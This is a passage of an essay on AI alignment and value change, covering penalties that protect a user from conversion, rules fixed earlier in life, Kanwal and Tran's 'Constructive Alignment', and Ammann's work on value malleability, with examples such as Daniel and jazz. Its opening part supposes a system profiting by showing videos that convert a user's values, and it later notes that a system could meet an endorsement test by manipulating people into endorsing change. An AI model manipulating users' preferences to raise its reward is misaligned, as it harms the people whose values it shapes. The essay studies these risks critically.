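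To protect Bob for as long as the system runs, his objection to conversion has to work as a rule that no number of later points can outweigh. Suppose the old Bob scores conversion by video at −1,000, on top of the −100 for the first video. If the system adds this to his current scores, showing him videos at every one of H steps yields −1,100 + 100(H − 1), while leaving him alone yields 10H. Showing videos then gives the higher total once H reaches 14, instead of 3. A larger penalty would only raise that threshold.

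But a strict rule makes mistakes harder to correct. At 20, a woman might forbid her assistant from ever showing her arguments against her religion, and at 40 she might want to see them. A system that follows only her first rule would hold her to it even then, while one that follows her latest rule could gain by changing that rule before changing anything else. One compromise would be to let her revise the rule after a month without the assistant, so that the assistant has less influence over her decision. Even then, the rule might come from her upbringing, like the wish of Friedman's obedient wife to have only obedient desires.

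People also have no settled view on most of the ways they could change, and asking them may create one, as the choice blindness experiments suggest. Kanwal and Tran (2026) therefore argue in *Constructive Alignment* that designers should govern how AI affects the development of people's preferences, not just satisfy existing ones. They want that development to be coherent, well informed, endorsed on reflection and protected from manipulation. These aims are sensible, but a system could meet the endorsement requirement by causing people to endorse the change, as Elsa's cult may have done.

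*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose answers to moral questions shift over time. Sometimes a system should follow the change. The later answer is probably the better guide if someone has thought harder about the question, but the earlier one may be better if they have stopped paying attention to some of the information. Developers can't tell which to use from the two answers alone, so they need to know what caused the shift.

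### Leaving room for people to change

Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI must neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. A designer who worries about Bob might neglect the second requirement and decide that a system should never change anyone's values. Daniel was bored by jazz at first and came to love it through patient listening. An assistant that served only his initial preferences would have been right, by those preferences, to tell him to skip the concert.

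In her essays on value change, Ammann describes George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant optimises for values he already has, or tries to make him more predictable, he is less likely to come across something he doesn't yet know how to value. A company that screens job applicants with AI faces a similar problem. A human recruiter might read an unusual application and realise that the company has been looking for the wrong qualities, but a system that applies the existing criteria more strictly won't lead the company to that realisation.

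Ammann argues that preventing such changes can wrong people even if they never miss the values they might have had, because it takes away some of their freedom to shape their own lives. Anyone who might be mistaken about what matters has reason to protect that freedom. Her argument is strongest when a system actively blocks a change, as Daniel's assistant would if it hid his friend's invitation because he probably won't enjoy the concert. If the assistant merely fails to recommend jazz, he can still go with his friend. But the difference shrinks as people rely on assistants for more of their choices, because they may never consider options the assistant doesn't mention.

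The assistant could instead tell Daniel about the concert, explain what his friend hears in the music, and stop mentioning jazz if he asks it to. This would probably count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, and requiring unanimity might rule it out, since the bored Daniel could object. But it leaves him free to stop and gives him reasons he can assess, unlike a feed that keeps playing jazz because he can't look away. Designers who want to allow the invitation but not the feed have to judge which ways of changing are good for people.
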